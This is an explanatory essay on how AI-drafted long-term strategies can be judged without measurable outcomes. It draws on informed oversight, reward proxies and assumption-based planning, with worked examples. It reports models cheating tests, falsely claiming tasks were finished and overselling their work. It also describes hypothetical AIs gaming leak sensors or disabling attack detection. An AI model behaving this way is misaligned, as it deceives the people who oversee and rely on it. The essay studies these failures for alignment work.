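# How AI systems can show people the reasoning behind strategies whose success cannot be measured

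## When can the success of a strategy not be measured?

A strategy is a plan of several actions toward a distant goal, chosen under uncertainty. Governments adopt strategies for energy supply, companies for entering a market, and parents for a child's schooling. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now draft strategies too, and a person, here called the evaluator, must accept, reject or rate them. The evaluator can sometimes wait for a score, but many strategies have no usable score, and the evaluator then has little to go on except the reasoning behind the plan.

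When a strategy can be scored, as in a game, people can tell how well it works without understanding the reasoning behind it. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in the second game startled expert players. They did not have to understand the move to learn that the program played well, since it won. *Domain-Level Explainability* (Andrulis, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) discusses this case alongside Dota 2, a team video game in which an OpenAI program plans over as many as 80,000 turns and gets no meaningful reward until the match ends. Success can be measured even with such a distant goal, because the match does end, the rules settle who won, and the developers can start another. Games provide an objective measure, a score of success that does not depend on the evaluator's opinion and arrives in time for the evaluator to use it. Andrulis and colleagues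 note that outside games, a representative test of how well a complex strategy performs is often impossible.

### What a plan rests on

Suppose a 40-year-old woman plans to leave her office job, live on her savings while she takes a two-year course in electrical work, and then set up as an electrician in her home town. A strategy's premises are the statements its recommendation depends on. Some of hers are environmental facts, which are statements about the present state of the world that observation could confirm or refute. Others are assumptions, which she takes as true without adequate evidence.

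| Premise | Kind | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The college has a free place this autumn | Environmental fact | A telephone call |
| Her account holds enough for two years at today's rent | Environmental fact | A bank statement and the lease |
| The town has few electricians now | Environmental fact, but she has not looked, so also an assumption | An afternoon with the local listings |
| The town will still need electricians in fifteen years | Assumption | Nothing available today |
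| Living near her parents matters more than a higher wage elsewhere | Value judgement | No observation |

The kinds overlap, as the third row shows. An environmental fact is a claim that somebody could check, but until somebody does, the plan assumes it is true, and it may be false. The last row belongs to neither kind. More evidence about wages would not tell her how much to value time with her parents, and a friend with other values could accept every other row and still reject the plan.

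She has to decide this autumn. If she skipped all this and waited to see how things turned out, she would need fifteen years to learn a good deal about whether the plan worked.

### Four ways a measure fails

Her difficulty, the simplest of the four, is that the result comes too late. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied experts who made long-term forecasts of political and economic events. As Kahneman and Klein (2009) recount in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, nobody could have known the result at the start, and only fifteen years later was it clear that the experts had done no better than untrained newspaper readers. Until then, anyone who followed the experts' advice did so without knowing how accurate their forecasts were. Ought, a research organisation that works on AI for reasoning, lists multi-decade forecasting, public policy and institutional planning as work for which outcome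 data range from expensive to impossible to get. Andrulis and colleagues point out that a decisive action may show its benefits only long afterwards, with results that look bad in between, so an evaluator who relies on interim figures may reject a good strategy.

Waiting does not make success measurable when a strategy runs only once and there is nothing to compare it with. After 1945 the United States adopted containment, a policy of limiting the spread of Soviet power, and in 1991 the Soviet Union dissolved. The outcome is known, but no one can observe how the Cold War would have gone under a different American policy. Kahneman and Klein argue that if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, the twentieth century would surely have gone differently, but no one can know how. The missing comparison prevents measurement more than the single occurrence does. The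 James Webb Space Telescope also launched only once, but anyone could judge its success by whether it returned images.

A third obstacle to measuring success, even with complete information, is that people weigh a strategy's results differently. The Three Gorges Dam in China generates a great deal of electricity and holds back floods, but its reservoir forced more than a million people to leave their homes. Two observers may agree on all the figures and still disagree on whether the dam was a success. *Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide for people who write test problems for AI systems, includes a check for this kind of disagreement. If two experts each wrote a procedure for marking answers to the same problem, any answer that passed one procedure should pass the other. The guide tells writers to reject tasks on which grading is subjective, such as "make this game more fun". Judging the success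 of the dam, or of most public policy, would fail the same check.

The last failure is the most misleading, because the evaluator does have a number, but it is a proxy for success that can be raised without succeeding. *Learning the Task or Learning the Verifier?* (2026) describes a task in LIBERO, a collection of robot tests, where the instruction is to stack a bowl on the front bowl but the scoring program requires the back one. A robot that obeys gets no credit, while one that has learned what the program rewards scores well by disobeying every time. This is a clerical error that a careful reader can fix. In other cases the measure is sensible, but a system reaches a good result on it the wrong way. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, collects figures that AI companies published about their own models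 in April 2026. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported in 29% of samples that it had finished. These are not rates for ordinary work, because an impossible task leaves no honest way to pass. But they do show that tests can pass, or a model can report success, when the task has not been done.

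The four failures call for different remedies, which is a reason to distinguish them. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that sorting tasks into easy and hard to verify is like sorting birds into ravens and non-ravens, and the objection seems fair. When a strategy's results come late, evaluators can sometimes score parts of it early, since a strategy memo usually contains a few predictions that can be checked within months. They can also fix some proxies with more care. But the Cold War cannot be rerun to test a strategy, and no amount of data settles how much displacing a village should count against generating a gigawatt of power.

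### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

AI researchers distinguish between crisp and fuzzy tasks, a distinction that applies to tasks in general and not only to strategies. Jan Leike, who works at Anthropic on alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), introduced it in 2024. Bowkis and colleagues treat it as a spectrum. At the crisp end, success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the right answer, as with a mathematical proof. A fuzzy task, such as their example of deciding what a research paper implies, lacks clear evaluation criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about an output. A LessWrong post from May 2026, *benchmarking real work*, adds that a task can be fuzzy because its goal is unclear or because it is hard to check whether a clear goal has been reached. The dam is fuzzy for the first reason and containment largely for the second.

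People can judge some fuzzy tasks well without being able to write down their criteria. They recognise a picture of a bus, for example, even though they cannot say exactly what makes it one. The concern for evaluators is a narrower class that Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise tasks, which are fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. If evaluators made only scattered errors, a panel of twenty would average most of them out, but if they all lean the same way, the panel will reach the same wrong answer with more confidence. The paper's historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium through which light waves supposedly travelled. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted it without supporting evidence, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 dislodged it. Physicists were able to correct the error because they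 could run the experiment. The paper is concerned with safety research done by AI, where a wrong conclusion might do harm before anyone could correct it, but the same holds for any strategy that nobody can safely try out first.

Whether long-term strategy is hard to supervise in this sense, or just fuzzy, is an empirical question about human judgement. Tetlock's result is some evidence that it is hard to supervise, at least when a strategy relies on long-range political forecasts.

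Fuzzy tasks are hard to grade, so they tend to be left out of benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). *benchmarking real work* argues that benchmarks may therefore overstate what AI can do on long projects. Its direct evidence is only an impression, which the post labels as anecdote, that models do worse on tasks that people grade by hand. But the exclusion of fuzzy tasks is hard to deny, since *Good Benchmarks* recommends it and names strategy documents among the tasks least suited to automatic grading.

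Effort may make some tasks less fuzzy, because people can write down much of what they want beyond a program that runs. *sudo L7* (2026) tests AI programmers on 60 realistic requests, marked against 1,287 criteria. To pass, an attempt must meet every criterion in a subset of 374. Of these, 203 are not tagged for functional correctness, and most of those concern such things as communication, truthful reporting and checking one's work. In his January 2026 essay *Alignment is not solved*, Leike suggests that where no measure exists, researchers could write a marking scheme, have AI systems optimise against it, and refine it until it is hard to cheat. He also reports that his team made little real progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, although they were a focus of its work for a good part of the year. A marking scheme for a forty-year strategy, however, can be no better than its writers' judgement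 of what a good strategy looks like, so a high mark under it is another proxy.

### When experience teaches judgement

If the marking scheme is only as good as its writers, it matters how people learn to judge strategies well. The obvious way is through experience, and psychologists have studied when experience leads to good judgment.

Robin Hogarth distinguished kind from wicked learning environments. *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) summarises him as saying that feedback is accurate and reliable in kind environments, and absent or biased in wicked ones. A meteorologist works in a kind environment because each forecast can be checked against the next day's weather. Kahneman and Klein illustrate the wicked kind with Hogarth's story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling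 the patient's tongue, and he did not wash his hands between patients. His predictions came true because he was spreading the disease, so the plentiful feedback he received only made him trust his own judgment.

Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree, since Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of intuition and Klein had studied fire commanders who make good decisions without comparing options. They found that they mostly agreed. They describe skilled intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation calls up something from memory. So a person can acquire it only if the environment is regular enough to contain valid cues and the person has an adequate opportunity to learn them, through prolonged practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, and some of them could spot a dangerous infection before a blood test showed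 it. Stock pickers don't meet the first, because a share's price would already reflect any public information that predicted it.

Strategies without an objective measure fail the second condition, whether or not they meet the first. Feedback is not rapid if the result takes fifteen years, and there is no practice if the strategy runs only once. Feedback is not unequivocal if people dispute what counts as success, and if the measure is a bad proxy, the evaluator is in the same position as the typhoid physician. Milder versions of these problems are common in ordinary work. *Expertise*, a teaching text on corporate decisions, observes that a manager will see few mergers in a career and that judges get no rapid feedback on their parole decisions.

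Long-term political forecasting probably fails the first condition too. Kahneman and Klein call the task "simply impossible", arguing that large historical developments are too complex to forecast. That claim is stronger than the evidence they cite. The experts Tetlock studied did no better than newspaper readers, which shows that their kind of expertise did not help, but some other method still might.

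Kahneman and Klein call expertise fractionated, meaning that professionals can be skilled at some tasks in their field and not at others. They mention auditors who are reliable on accounts receivable but much less so on signs of fraud. Similarly, an energy official may know to the month how long a power line takes to build but have no tested skill at judging a forty-year energy plan that contains power lines. Their two conditions apply only to intuition, so working through a plan's premises one at a time may still be worthwhile when the second condition fails. But an evaluator's feeling of having got it right is then weak evidence that the judgement is correct. Kahneman and Klein report that confidence often depends on the internal consistency of information and not its quality, so flimsy, repetitive evidence can produce great certainty, and a fluent, coherent plan can easily do the same.

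### Ratings as a training signal

Language models, the AI systems that write text, are good at producing fluent plans, partly because of how developers train them. Developers first train a model to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing. They then ask people which of several answers to the same request is better, and train a second program, a reward model, to predict those ratings. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher predicted ratings, a procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. For mathematics and programming, they can often replace the ratings with an automatic check of the final result. Both methods are forms of outcome-based supervision when only the final output counts, as opposed to process-based supervision, which judges the steps of the reasoning. No automatic check exists for a strategy whose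 result lies decades away, so developers have to rely on the opinion of raters who have never seen such a strategy succeed or fail. That opinion is only a proxy for the strategy's quality, and a model can earn a higher rating by making a plan look better than it is. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt reports from his own use of current systems that they often oversell their work and play down its problems, mostly on larger and more difficult tasks.

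Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. If someone asks about the plan to retrain as an electrician, a model might write in its chain of thought that the college has a free place, work out how long the savings will last, and recommend the course, without mentioning whether the town will need electricians in fifteen years.

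## Why would a human evaluator need the premises behind an AI's strategy?

The model that recommended the electrician's course never mentioned the premise most likely to sink the plan. If the woman reads only the recommendation, she cannot tell that the model left out future demand. If she reads the reasoning, she has at least a chance of noticing the gap. That seems a sufficient case for showing it to her, but the case depends on four claims that somebody could deny:

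1. A person, and not the AI, should choose the strategy.
2. No result will arrive in time to guide the choice, so the person has to judge the plan by its reasoning.
3. People who judge a plan without knowing what the AI knows about it will approve some bad plans.
4. Nothing else, such as the AI's past success, can take the place of the premises.

### Why a person chooses at all

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that even if an AI plans better than any person, people can use its planning ability and still choose the strategy themselves, because an AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. Computers already guide missiles and trade shares without asking permission because a human would be too slow, but strategic decisions have higher stakes, allow more time, and may have ambiguous criteria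 for a good choice. A strategy that people chose slowly can still include fast actions. For example, the United States worked out its nuclear strategy over decades, and that strategy provides for immediate counterstrikes.

Drexler therefore expects senior decision makers to keep their authority. Unless they are very confident that an AI will choose as they would want, the risks of handing over more decisions grow while the benefits diminish. This forecast could be wrong, since a company whose rival lets an AI revise its strategy every night may decide that a monthly board meeting is too slow. Drexler answers that events requiring a very fast, large and unplanned change of strategy will probably be rare, but he offers no evidence of how rare.

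The ambiguity of the criteria is a better reason for a person to choose, because it remains however fast events move. Suppose an AI drafts three plans for a town's water supply. A reservoir costs £40 million and floods 30 homes, a pipeline costs £60 million and floods none, and a larger reservoir costs £70 million and floods 50. Drexler suggests that an AI should apply Pareto criteria, which means discarding an option only if another is at least as good in every respect and better in some. This rules out the larger reservoir, since the pipeline is cheaper and floods no homes. Choosing between the other two requires a judgment that computation can't settle, about whether saving 30 homes is worth £20 million.

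So far, the town's official has a reason to choose but little reason to read the premises. If the figures are right, she can weigh homes against money without knowing where the figures came from. Drexler even allows that a decision maker in a hurry could scan a menu of "presumably excellent options" and make "a quick, gut choice". That is harmless if the options are excellent, but it gives the town little protection if they aren't, because she would choose just as quickly from poor options that looked excellent.

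Drexler warns that systems which give people what they think they want can still do great harm, and compares them to news that spreads whether or not it is true and food that stimulates the appetite whether or not it is healthy. He argues that developers can optimise a system to predict what would follow if a client took a given action, rather than to get its advice accepted, so that it has no incentive to steer the client. But this training needs results to learn from, and there are none for a forty-year water plan. If developers train on people's approval instead, they are again optimising the system to get its advice accepted.

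### Judging a plan by its structure

Ought argues that when people cannot judge work by its results, the main thing left for them to judge is whether it is structurally the right thing to do. People already rely on this kind of judgement. Archaeologists have no dated record of the first stone tools, so they infer a tool's age from the layer of sediment around it, and the layer's age from iron-bearing minerals that preserve the state of the Earth's magnetic field when the layer formed. Anyone who doubts the date can challenge a specific step in that reasoning.

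Ought gives a more everyday example of someone wondering whether iron supplements would help them. They specify the supplement and the benefit, search for studies, discard those with unsuitable participants or a high risk of bias, and combine the rest. They may never find out what the tablets did for them, because they can't know how they would have fared without them. But if they list the studies they relied on, a friend who knows of a flaw in one can point it out.

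The same contrast applies to an AI that advises a business. One design trains the system on the returns from past trades, product launches and hires, so that it learns to pick actions that look good in hindsight. Another trains it to propose actions that look good in advance to a human supervisor, who uses AI tools to examine them thoroughly. Ought also describes a compromise, in which the system imitates choices people made in advance and a separate predictor of long-term results chooses among actions that look about equally good. When a strategy takes decades to play out, there are no results to train on, so training has to rely on the supervisor's judgment in advance.

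Ought also argues that an AI trained on its results will eventually have an incentive to game the way those results are measured. If a water company rewards its AI when sensors report fewer leaks, the AI could raise its score by recommending fewer sensors. Ought worries that much more capable systems could tamper with the sensors themselves or corrupt the institutions that check them.

Ought's examples support judging by structure less than they first appear to. With both the James Webb Space Telescope and magnetic dating, people could trust an untested whole because somebody had tested the parts. Engineers expected the telescope to work before it launched because it consisted of well-understood modules and would unfold according to a well-understood plan. But they understood the modules partly because they had cooled the mirrors in a vacuum chamber and unfolded the sunshield on the ground.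 Magnetic dating relies on rocks whose ages geologists had measured by other means.

Some parts of a water plan have been tested and others haven't. Engineers know how much water a pipe of a given width will carry, but nobody has tested whether the town's residents will accept water meters in 2050. A tidy structure is good evidence only as far as its parts have been tested, so the official needs to know which parts have been. She can't tell from a summary that describes the pipes and the meters with equal confidence. This seems to be a stronger reason for listing premises one by one than the general benefits of good structure.

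An AI can still game an evaluation of its process, because the supervisor's approval of each step is itself a measure, and a step can look sound when it isn't. Ought's claim is more defensible as a comparison, namely that a person is less likely to be fooled about one short step than about a whole forty-year plan.

Ought also concedes that end-to-end training, which adjusts all of a system's parts together to raise one final score, could almost always do better on that score. In image recognition and language, systems trained this way replaced more structured ones. But the parts of such a system no longer mean anything on their own. MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi, has a component that looks like a model of the game. Training shaped that component only to help predict good moves, so it need not represent anything a person would recognise. A strategy from such a system might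 have no premises that anyone could read.

When Ought posted the argument on the AI Alignment Forum, a reader asked why the people who run a system would keep its parts understandable if they could get a better score by giving that up. Someone replied that a system trained only on results may misbehave in situations unlike its training, and that its operators would care about this. The exchange is about whether companies will build understandable systems, but evaluators need them whether or not companies do. Operators should also have less incentive to give up understandability in long-term strategy than in chess, because long-term strategy has no final score to optimize. But developers could still train a system end to end on human approval.

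### When the AI knows more than the evaluator

A supervisor who examines every step can still miss something that the AI has taken into account. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano called this the informed oversight problem in 2016. In his setup, an agent proposes actions and an overseer's ratings train it. For long-term plans, the rating has to include the overseer's own prediction of what will happen.

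Suppose the official oversees an AI that drafts water plans. Among the documents the AI has processed is an old geological survey, which shows that channels run through the limestone under the valley, so a reservoir there would leak. The official has never seen the survey. Her ratings out of ten might look like this:

| Plan | Rating without the survey | Rating with the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Reservoir | 8 | 2 |
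| Pipeline | 6 | 6 |

One sentence about the limestone would have reversed the evaluator's ranking. If she rates the plans without the survey, training on her ratings pushes the AI towards proposing the reservoir, even if the AI has no intention of deceiving her.

Informed oversight means that the evaluator can learn everything the AI knows about how good its proposal is. An AI "knows" something in this sense if it could use the information to predict how the plan would turn out. The condition can be put mathematically. Let U(a) be the true value of an action a, and let the evaluator's rating r(a) be the value she expects, given her information. If she has all of the AI's information, and perhaps more of her own, then

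E[r(a) | the AI's information] = E[U(a) | the AI's information]

The left side is the AI's best prediction of the rating, and the right side is its best estimate of the action's value. When the two are equal for every action, an AI that seeks high ratings gains nothing by proposing a plan it expects to be worse. In the reservoir case they are far apart, because the AI can predict a rating of 8 for a plan worth 2. The equation also assumes that the evaluator draws the right conclusions from the information she has, which is hard for an official who has already read several reports that afternoon.

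An evaluator can be cleverer than the AI and still need to see the premises behind its strategy. If a Sudoku puzzle has many valid solutions, an AI might find one and submit only a few of its squares. A better player can solve the puzzle herself, but if her solution differs, she still doesn't know whether the AI's squares belong to another valid solution. She could check the AI's full grid in a minute. In Christiano's original example, an AI is supposed to produce new art, and a judge who doesn't know which painting it copied may reward the copy.

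Christiano argues that an evaluator who protects herself by refusing every plan she doesn't understand gives up too much. If an AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with physics that nobody can follow, people can either build it and see whether it works, or refuse and permanently forgo a large range of things the AI could do for them. They can't test a long-term strategy this way because the results would come too late. The evaluator also can't draw a clear line between plans she understands and plans she doesn't, since any plan has some consequences she can foresee and others she can't. She can safely accept more plans if she can check more of their premises.

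She could also ask the AI to explain its plan, but sometimes she needs a hint about why the plan is bad, and an AI whose training rewards approval has no incentive to give her one. The AI may also rely on statistical patterns in its training data that it cannot express as reasons. In the reservoir example, a ten-page explanation of rainfall, cost and construction could be entirely accurate and still leave her rating at 8. The argument from informed oversight therefore supports disclosing the facts against a plan as much as those for it.

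Christiano wrote that it was unclear whether any general method could give an overseer enough insight, and that delegation might have inherent limits. The requirement is somewhat milder than it sounds, though, because the official needs to know about the limestone but not how the AI's billions of internal numbers encode it.

### How choosing the best-rated plan inflates its rating

*Informed oversight through an entropy-maximization objective*, a forum post, attributes part of the problem to the range of strategies an AI can choose from. The overseer may rate many of them as good, and if some of those are actually bad, the AI may pick a bad one. The post adds that the problem would disappear if her ratings had a single peak and everything substantially different scored lower. Ratings of long-term strategies rarely have a single peak, since a reservoir, a pipeline and a desalination plant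 can all seem good at the same time.

Ordinary errors of judgement are enough to make the chosen plan look better than it is, even when no facts are hidden. Suppose, for illustration, an AI drafts several plans, each worth 50 points out of 100. The evaluator's ratings are unbiased but have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10 points, so about two-thirds of them fall between 40 and 60. If the AI offers her a plan at random, she will rate it 50 on average. If it offers the plan she rates highest, her average rating will be above 50, because that plan is the one with the most favourable error.

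| Number of plans | Expected overrating, in standard deviations | Expected top rating if her error is 10 points | Expected top rating if her error is 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 65 | 58 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 75 | 63 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 82 | 66 |

Nobody in this example has cheated. The same thing happens at auctions, where the company that wins the drilling rights to an oil field is often the one that most overestimated how much oil it holds.

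The overrating grows slowly with the number of plans but in direct proportion to the evaluator's error. With 1,000 plans, halving her error reduces the overrating from about 32 points to 16. If her judgement didn't improve, the AI would have to cut the number of plans to about 12 to get the same reduction.

Because all the plans in this example are equally good, the evaluator's errors give her false expectations but not a worse plan. When plans differ in quality, her errors can also leave her with a worse plan. Suppose the plans' true values also vary around 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and the AI offers her the highest-rated of 100. On average, she will rate it about 85, but its true value will be about 68, so half of its apparent advantage over an average plan is error. If her error is 5 points instead of 10, she will get a better plan, with a true value of about 72, and judge it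 more accurately, rating it about 78.

If the evaluator knows that the AI picked the best of 100 plans, she can correct her expectations by subtracting the expected overrating from the winner's rating. This doesn't help her find a better plan, because subtracting the same amount from every rating leaves the same plan on top. To choose differently, she needs information that bears on one plan more than another, such as the survey of the limestone.

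The problem can be milder or worse than the illustration suggests. If she overrates every plan by the same amount, choosing the highest-rated one adds no further error. But if a few of her errors are far larger than a normal distribution would produce, as with the leaking reservoir, a wide search is likely to find one of them. The problem can also arise without an AI drafting a thousand plans for each request, because training on ratings has already made it more likely to produce the kinds of plan that raters liked. The arithmetic does not establish that reading premises halves anyone's error. If the AI mentions only the premises that make a plan attractive, reading them could increase her error.

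### Would a good track record be enough?

The official might not need the AI's reasons if she could show that it had usually been right. Suppose it has recommended designs for 300 small water projects, and every one of them worked. If the projects were independent and alike, she can be about 95% confident that its failure rate on such projects is below 1%. Few human advisers have a record that good, and she might reasonably rely on it instead of reading premises she only half understands.

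However, the record covers projects like those 300. Ought points out that it is much easier to gather data and exceed human ability on short tasks, such as predicting consequences 30 minutes ahead, than on long ones, such as predicting them 30 years ahead. An AI could therefore build an excellent record on the tasks that least help her judge a forty-year plan. AI systems' skill might carry over from task to task better or worse than the fractionated expertise of human professionals does, and nobody can measure how well it carries over to forty-year plans without waiting for some of them to finish.

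A record is also only as reliable as the measurements behind it. Christiano describes an AI assigned to protect a computer network, whose owner rewards it when no attack appears to have happened. A year without alarms could mean that the AI stopped every attack or that it disabled the means of detecting them. If people accept apparent success as sufficient, the AI may again know something about that success that they do not.

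But Christiano grants that "similar things have gone well before" is an important kind of reasoning that people can't leave out, because many actions have good results for reasons that are hard to discover. An evaluator who ignored track records entirely would reject a lot of good advice.

A track record can spare the official from checking some premises, but she needs to see the premises to know which ones it covers. If the AI has accurately estimated the costs of 300 pipelines, she has good reason to believe its figure of £60 million and can spend her time checking other premises. But that record is not evidence that residents will accept water meters in 2050.

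### Could a simulation replace judgement?

Engineers could instead simulate each water plan and choose the one that performs best. Suppose they run 10,000 simulated futures with different rainfall, and the pipeline beats the reservoir in 8,300 of them. That figure depends on the simulation's premises, even though it looks like a measured result. Every run may assume that the neighbouring region will still sell the town its water in 2050, and if that is false, all 10,000 runs are wrong in the same way. A simulation works out what follows from its premises much faster and more consistently than a person could, but the premises need support from outside the simulation. Someone also has to decide what counts as performing best, including how much weight to give the 30 homes and the £20 million.

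This reply is weaker where engineers have checked a model against measurements. A good model of water flow predicts the pressure in a pipe better than any official could by reading about it, and she would be foolish to overrule it. Engineers can also use simulation to find which premises deserve attention, by changing one input at a time and checking whether the pipeline is still the best strategy. If that changes only when the neighbouring region stops selling water, then continued sales are a load-bearing assumption, meaning one whose failure would change which strategy is best. An official who faces forty inputs might then need to examine only three, although varying the inputs cannot reveal the importance of something the engineers left out of the model.

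### Don't people trust experts without their reasons?

Most people take the tablets their doctor prescribes without asking how they work. They can rely on trials that measured what happened to other patients, and on regulators who read the evidence before approving the drug. Few airline passengers could follow the pilot's reasoning, but a very large number of flights have landed safely. A forty-year strategy proposed by an AI has no measured results like these, so a human evaluator needs to see the reasoning behind it. Titles and reputations are no substitute for measured results, as the record of Tetlock's political experts showed.

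The reply fails for some experts, however. People trust historians and constitutional lawyers largely because other specialists can read their arguments and attack them, even though nobody can measure whether an account of the causes of the First World War succeeded. The person who relies on the conclusion usually leaves it to others to examine the premises. The claim that the evaluator herself needs the premises is therefore too strong. She may need only good reason to believe that capable people who don't depend on the approval of the AI or its maker have looked for faults in the premises and told her what they found.

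An official who can't interpret a geological survey can ask a geologist about the limestone if the AI has disclosed that its plan depends on it. The geologist can tell her whether the reservoir will leak, but has no special authority on whether the town should flood 30 homes to save £20 million, so she can't delegate that decision in the same way.

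## What should an AI disclose about a strategy?

An AI can't tell the official everything that went into a plan, so it needs a rule for deciding which premises it must disclose, such as the one about the limestone under the reservoir. An invented case shows what the rule has to achieve.

A coastal town expects the sea to rise. It can build a high wall now for £100 million, or build a low wall for £40 million and raise it later if necessary. Raising it would cost £90 million in present value, which is the amount the town would have to set aside today for it to grow enough to pay the later bill. If p is the chance that the wall will need raising, the expected cost of starting with the low wall is 40 + 90p million pounds, which is below £100 million as long as p is below 2/3. An AI estimates p at 0.4, calculates an expected cost of £76 million, and recommends starting with the low wall.

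The arithmetic is correct, but it takes for granted that the town will be able to raise the wall when the time comes. By then there may be houses on the strip of land behind it, or the government may refuse permission. Suppose something blocks the second stage with probability q, and the flood that follows costs £300 million. The staged wall's expected cost is then

40 + p[(1 − q) × 90 + q × 300] = 40 + p(90 + 210q)

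With p at 0.4, this comes to 76 + 84q, which exceeds 100 once q is above about 0.29. The official would learn from the first calculation that staging saves £24 million, but not that it is the more expensive choice if there is a one-in-three chance that nobody can build the second stage.

### Finding the load-bearing premises

Military planners faced this problem around 1990, when the Soviet bloc collapsed while researchers at RAND, an American research institute, were helping the US Army plan up to 30 years ahead. Extrapolating from current trends was no longer much use. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes the method the researchers developed instead. Planners start from an existing plan, list what it assumes about the world, and ask which of those assumptions could fail within the period the plan covers. An assumption counts as important if the plan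 would have to change significantly were it false. In a later book of the same title, James Dewar calls such assumptions load-bearing.

This test can give surprising results. The Army assumed that it would fight alongside other countries' forces, and it had spent a great deal of money preparing to do so. But its concept for future battles did not depend on this assumption, because its operations would stay the same if it had to fight alone. The concept did depend on the assumption that American long-range weapons would be effective, and was in serious trouble without it.

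In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar distinguishes how much a plan depends on an assumption from how likely the assumption is to fail. A plan for a dinner for two depends heavily on the guest being free that evening, so that assumption is load-bearing. It is also vulnerable if the dinner is a first date, but fairly safe if it is for a spouse's birthday. Assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable are the most likely to cause a nasty surprise.

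The test can be more exact for the sea wall. If the AI puts the chance of blocking at 0.1, the expected cost of staging is £84.4 million. Changing one premise at a time then shows how wrong each would have to be for the high wall to be cheaper.

| Premise | Value the AI used | The high wall is cheaper if the true value is |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the high wall now | £100 million | below £84 million |
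| Cost of the low wall now | £40 million | above £56 million |
| Cost of raising the wall later | £90 million | above £133 million |
| Chance that the wall needs raising | 0.4 | above 0.54 |
| Chance that something blocks the raising | 0.1 | above 0.29 |
| Damage if the town floods | £300 million | above £690 million |

Any of the six estimates could reverse the recommendation if it were wrong enough, so the official also needs to know how wrong each might be. Building costs often overrun by 40%, but whatever made the low wall more expensive would probably make the high wall more expensive too. The damage estimate would have to more than double to reverse the recommendation. The two probabilities are much less reliable, because nobody has measured either, and someone who says 0.1 about a planning dispute in 25 years could as easily have said 0.3.

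Varying one premise at a time can also miss a danger. Staging still wins if the chance of needing to raise the wall is 0.5 instead of 0.4, or if the chance of blocking is 0.2 instead of 0.1. If both change, staging costs £106 million and loses. How much the chance of blocking matters depends on the chance of needing to raise the wall. When the latter is below 0.2, staging wins even if blocking is certain, but at 0.6, a 0.05 chance of blocking is enough to make it lose. A useful disclosure would therefore present these two premises together.

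The table also omits an assumption behind two of the values the AI used, the cost of raising the wall and the flood damage. Both are later costs converted to present value, which depends on an interest rate. Suppose the town would raise the wall in 25 years, or flood then if it couldn't, and the AI discounted later costs at 3% a year. The £90 million would then represent a cost of about £188 million in 25 years. At any rate below about 1.8%, the high wall is cheaper. The choice of rate is partly a value judgement about how much today's taxpayers should pay to spare later ones, and the official may not realise that the AI has made it for her.

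### Premises that nobody wrote down

The first calculation left out blocking, and checking its numbers more carefully would not have revealed the omission. Dewar estimates that any significant plan contains dozens or hundreds of assumptions, most of them unstated and most of them harmless, such as that people will keep buying electrical goods, but a few of the unstated ones are dangerous.

Dewar and colleagues at RAND examined the Army's concept for future warfare and agreed with its developers on 23 assumptions, 15 explicit and eight implicit. In the sample they published, the RAND team judged only the implicit assumptions to be arguably important. This is one case, and the people who devised the method did the judging. The finding is still plausible, because planners who have written an assumption down have at least had a chance to prepare for its failure.

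They looked for hidden assumptions by identifying the choices in the plan. A decision to stress attack over defence is useful here because one can ask what would have to be true for it to be right, while a promise to train the best possible soldiers reveals little because any army would make it. "Build low and raise later" is a choice of the first kind. It is right if the strip of land stays empty, the town can still borrow money, and the old foundations can bear a taller wall. The official can ask an AI to check its own plan this way, and software can do some of the searching.

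To find out which assumptions might fail, the team asked experts to imagine waking after 30 years asleep. The experts could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world to work out what the Army was now for. Sixteen people began the exercise and 14 completed all three rounds. Their questions showed what they thought might have changed, and the team matched these against the list of assumptions. One expert asked whether the United States was still acting as the world's policeman, which was an assumption in the Army's concept. An engineer who woke up beside the sea wall in 25 years might first ask whether anyone had built behind it.

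Intelligence analysts use a similar exercise called the key assumptions check. They write down their current conclusion and list every assumption it depends on, stated or unstated. For each one, they ask why they believe it and what would make it false. In October 2002, police around Washington spent weeks looking for a sniper in a white van, but the two killers were using a dark blue saloon car. If investigators had listed "the sniper drives a white van" as an assumption, the check would have required them to ask how reliable the witnesses were.

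Other people can also add to a written list. Dewar suggests presenting it as all the load-bearing assumptions the planners could think of, because a fresh reader will often add one that seems too obvious to mention. In 2000 his team pointed out to a manufacturing company that its plans seemed to assume the economic boom would continue. The head of planning was taken aback, and the market turned before the company had finished considering that the boom might end. Dewar reports that applying the method typically reveals one or two such assumptions. An AI should also present its list as open to additions, because an official who believes the list is complete has less reason to look for what is missing.

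It is hard to establish whether all this leads to better plans. Dewar and colleagues concede that following one plan over time can't prove that a planning method works unless a competing plan runs in parallel. They count the method a success because planners found it useful. This is weaker evidence, but stronger evidence is hardly possible for the plans the method was meant for.

### Where a premise comes from and how sure the AI is

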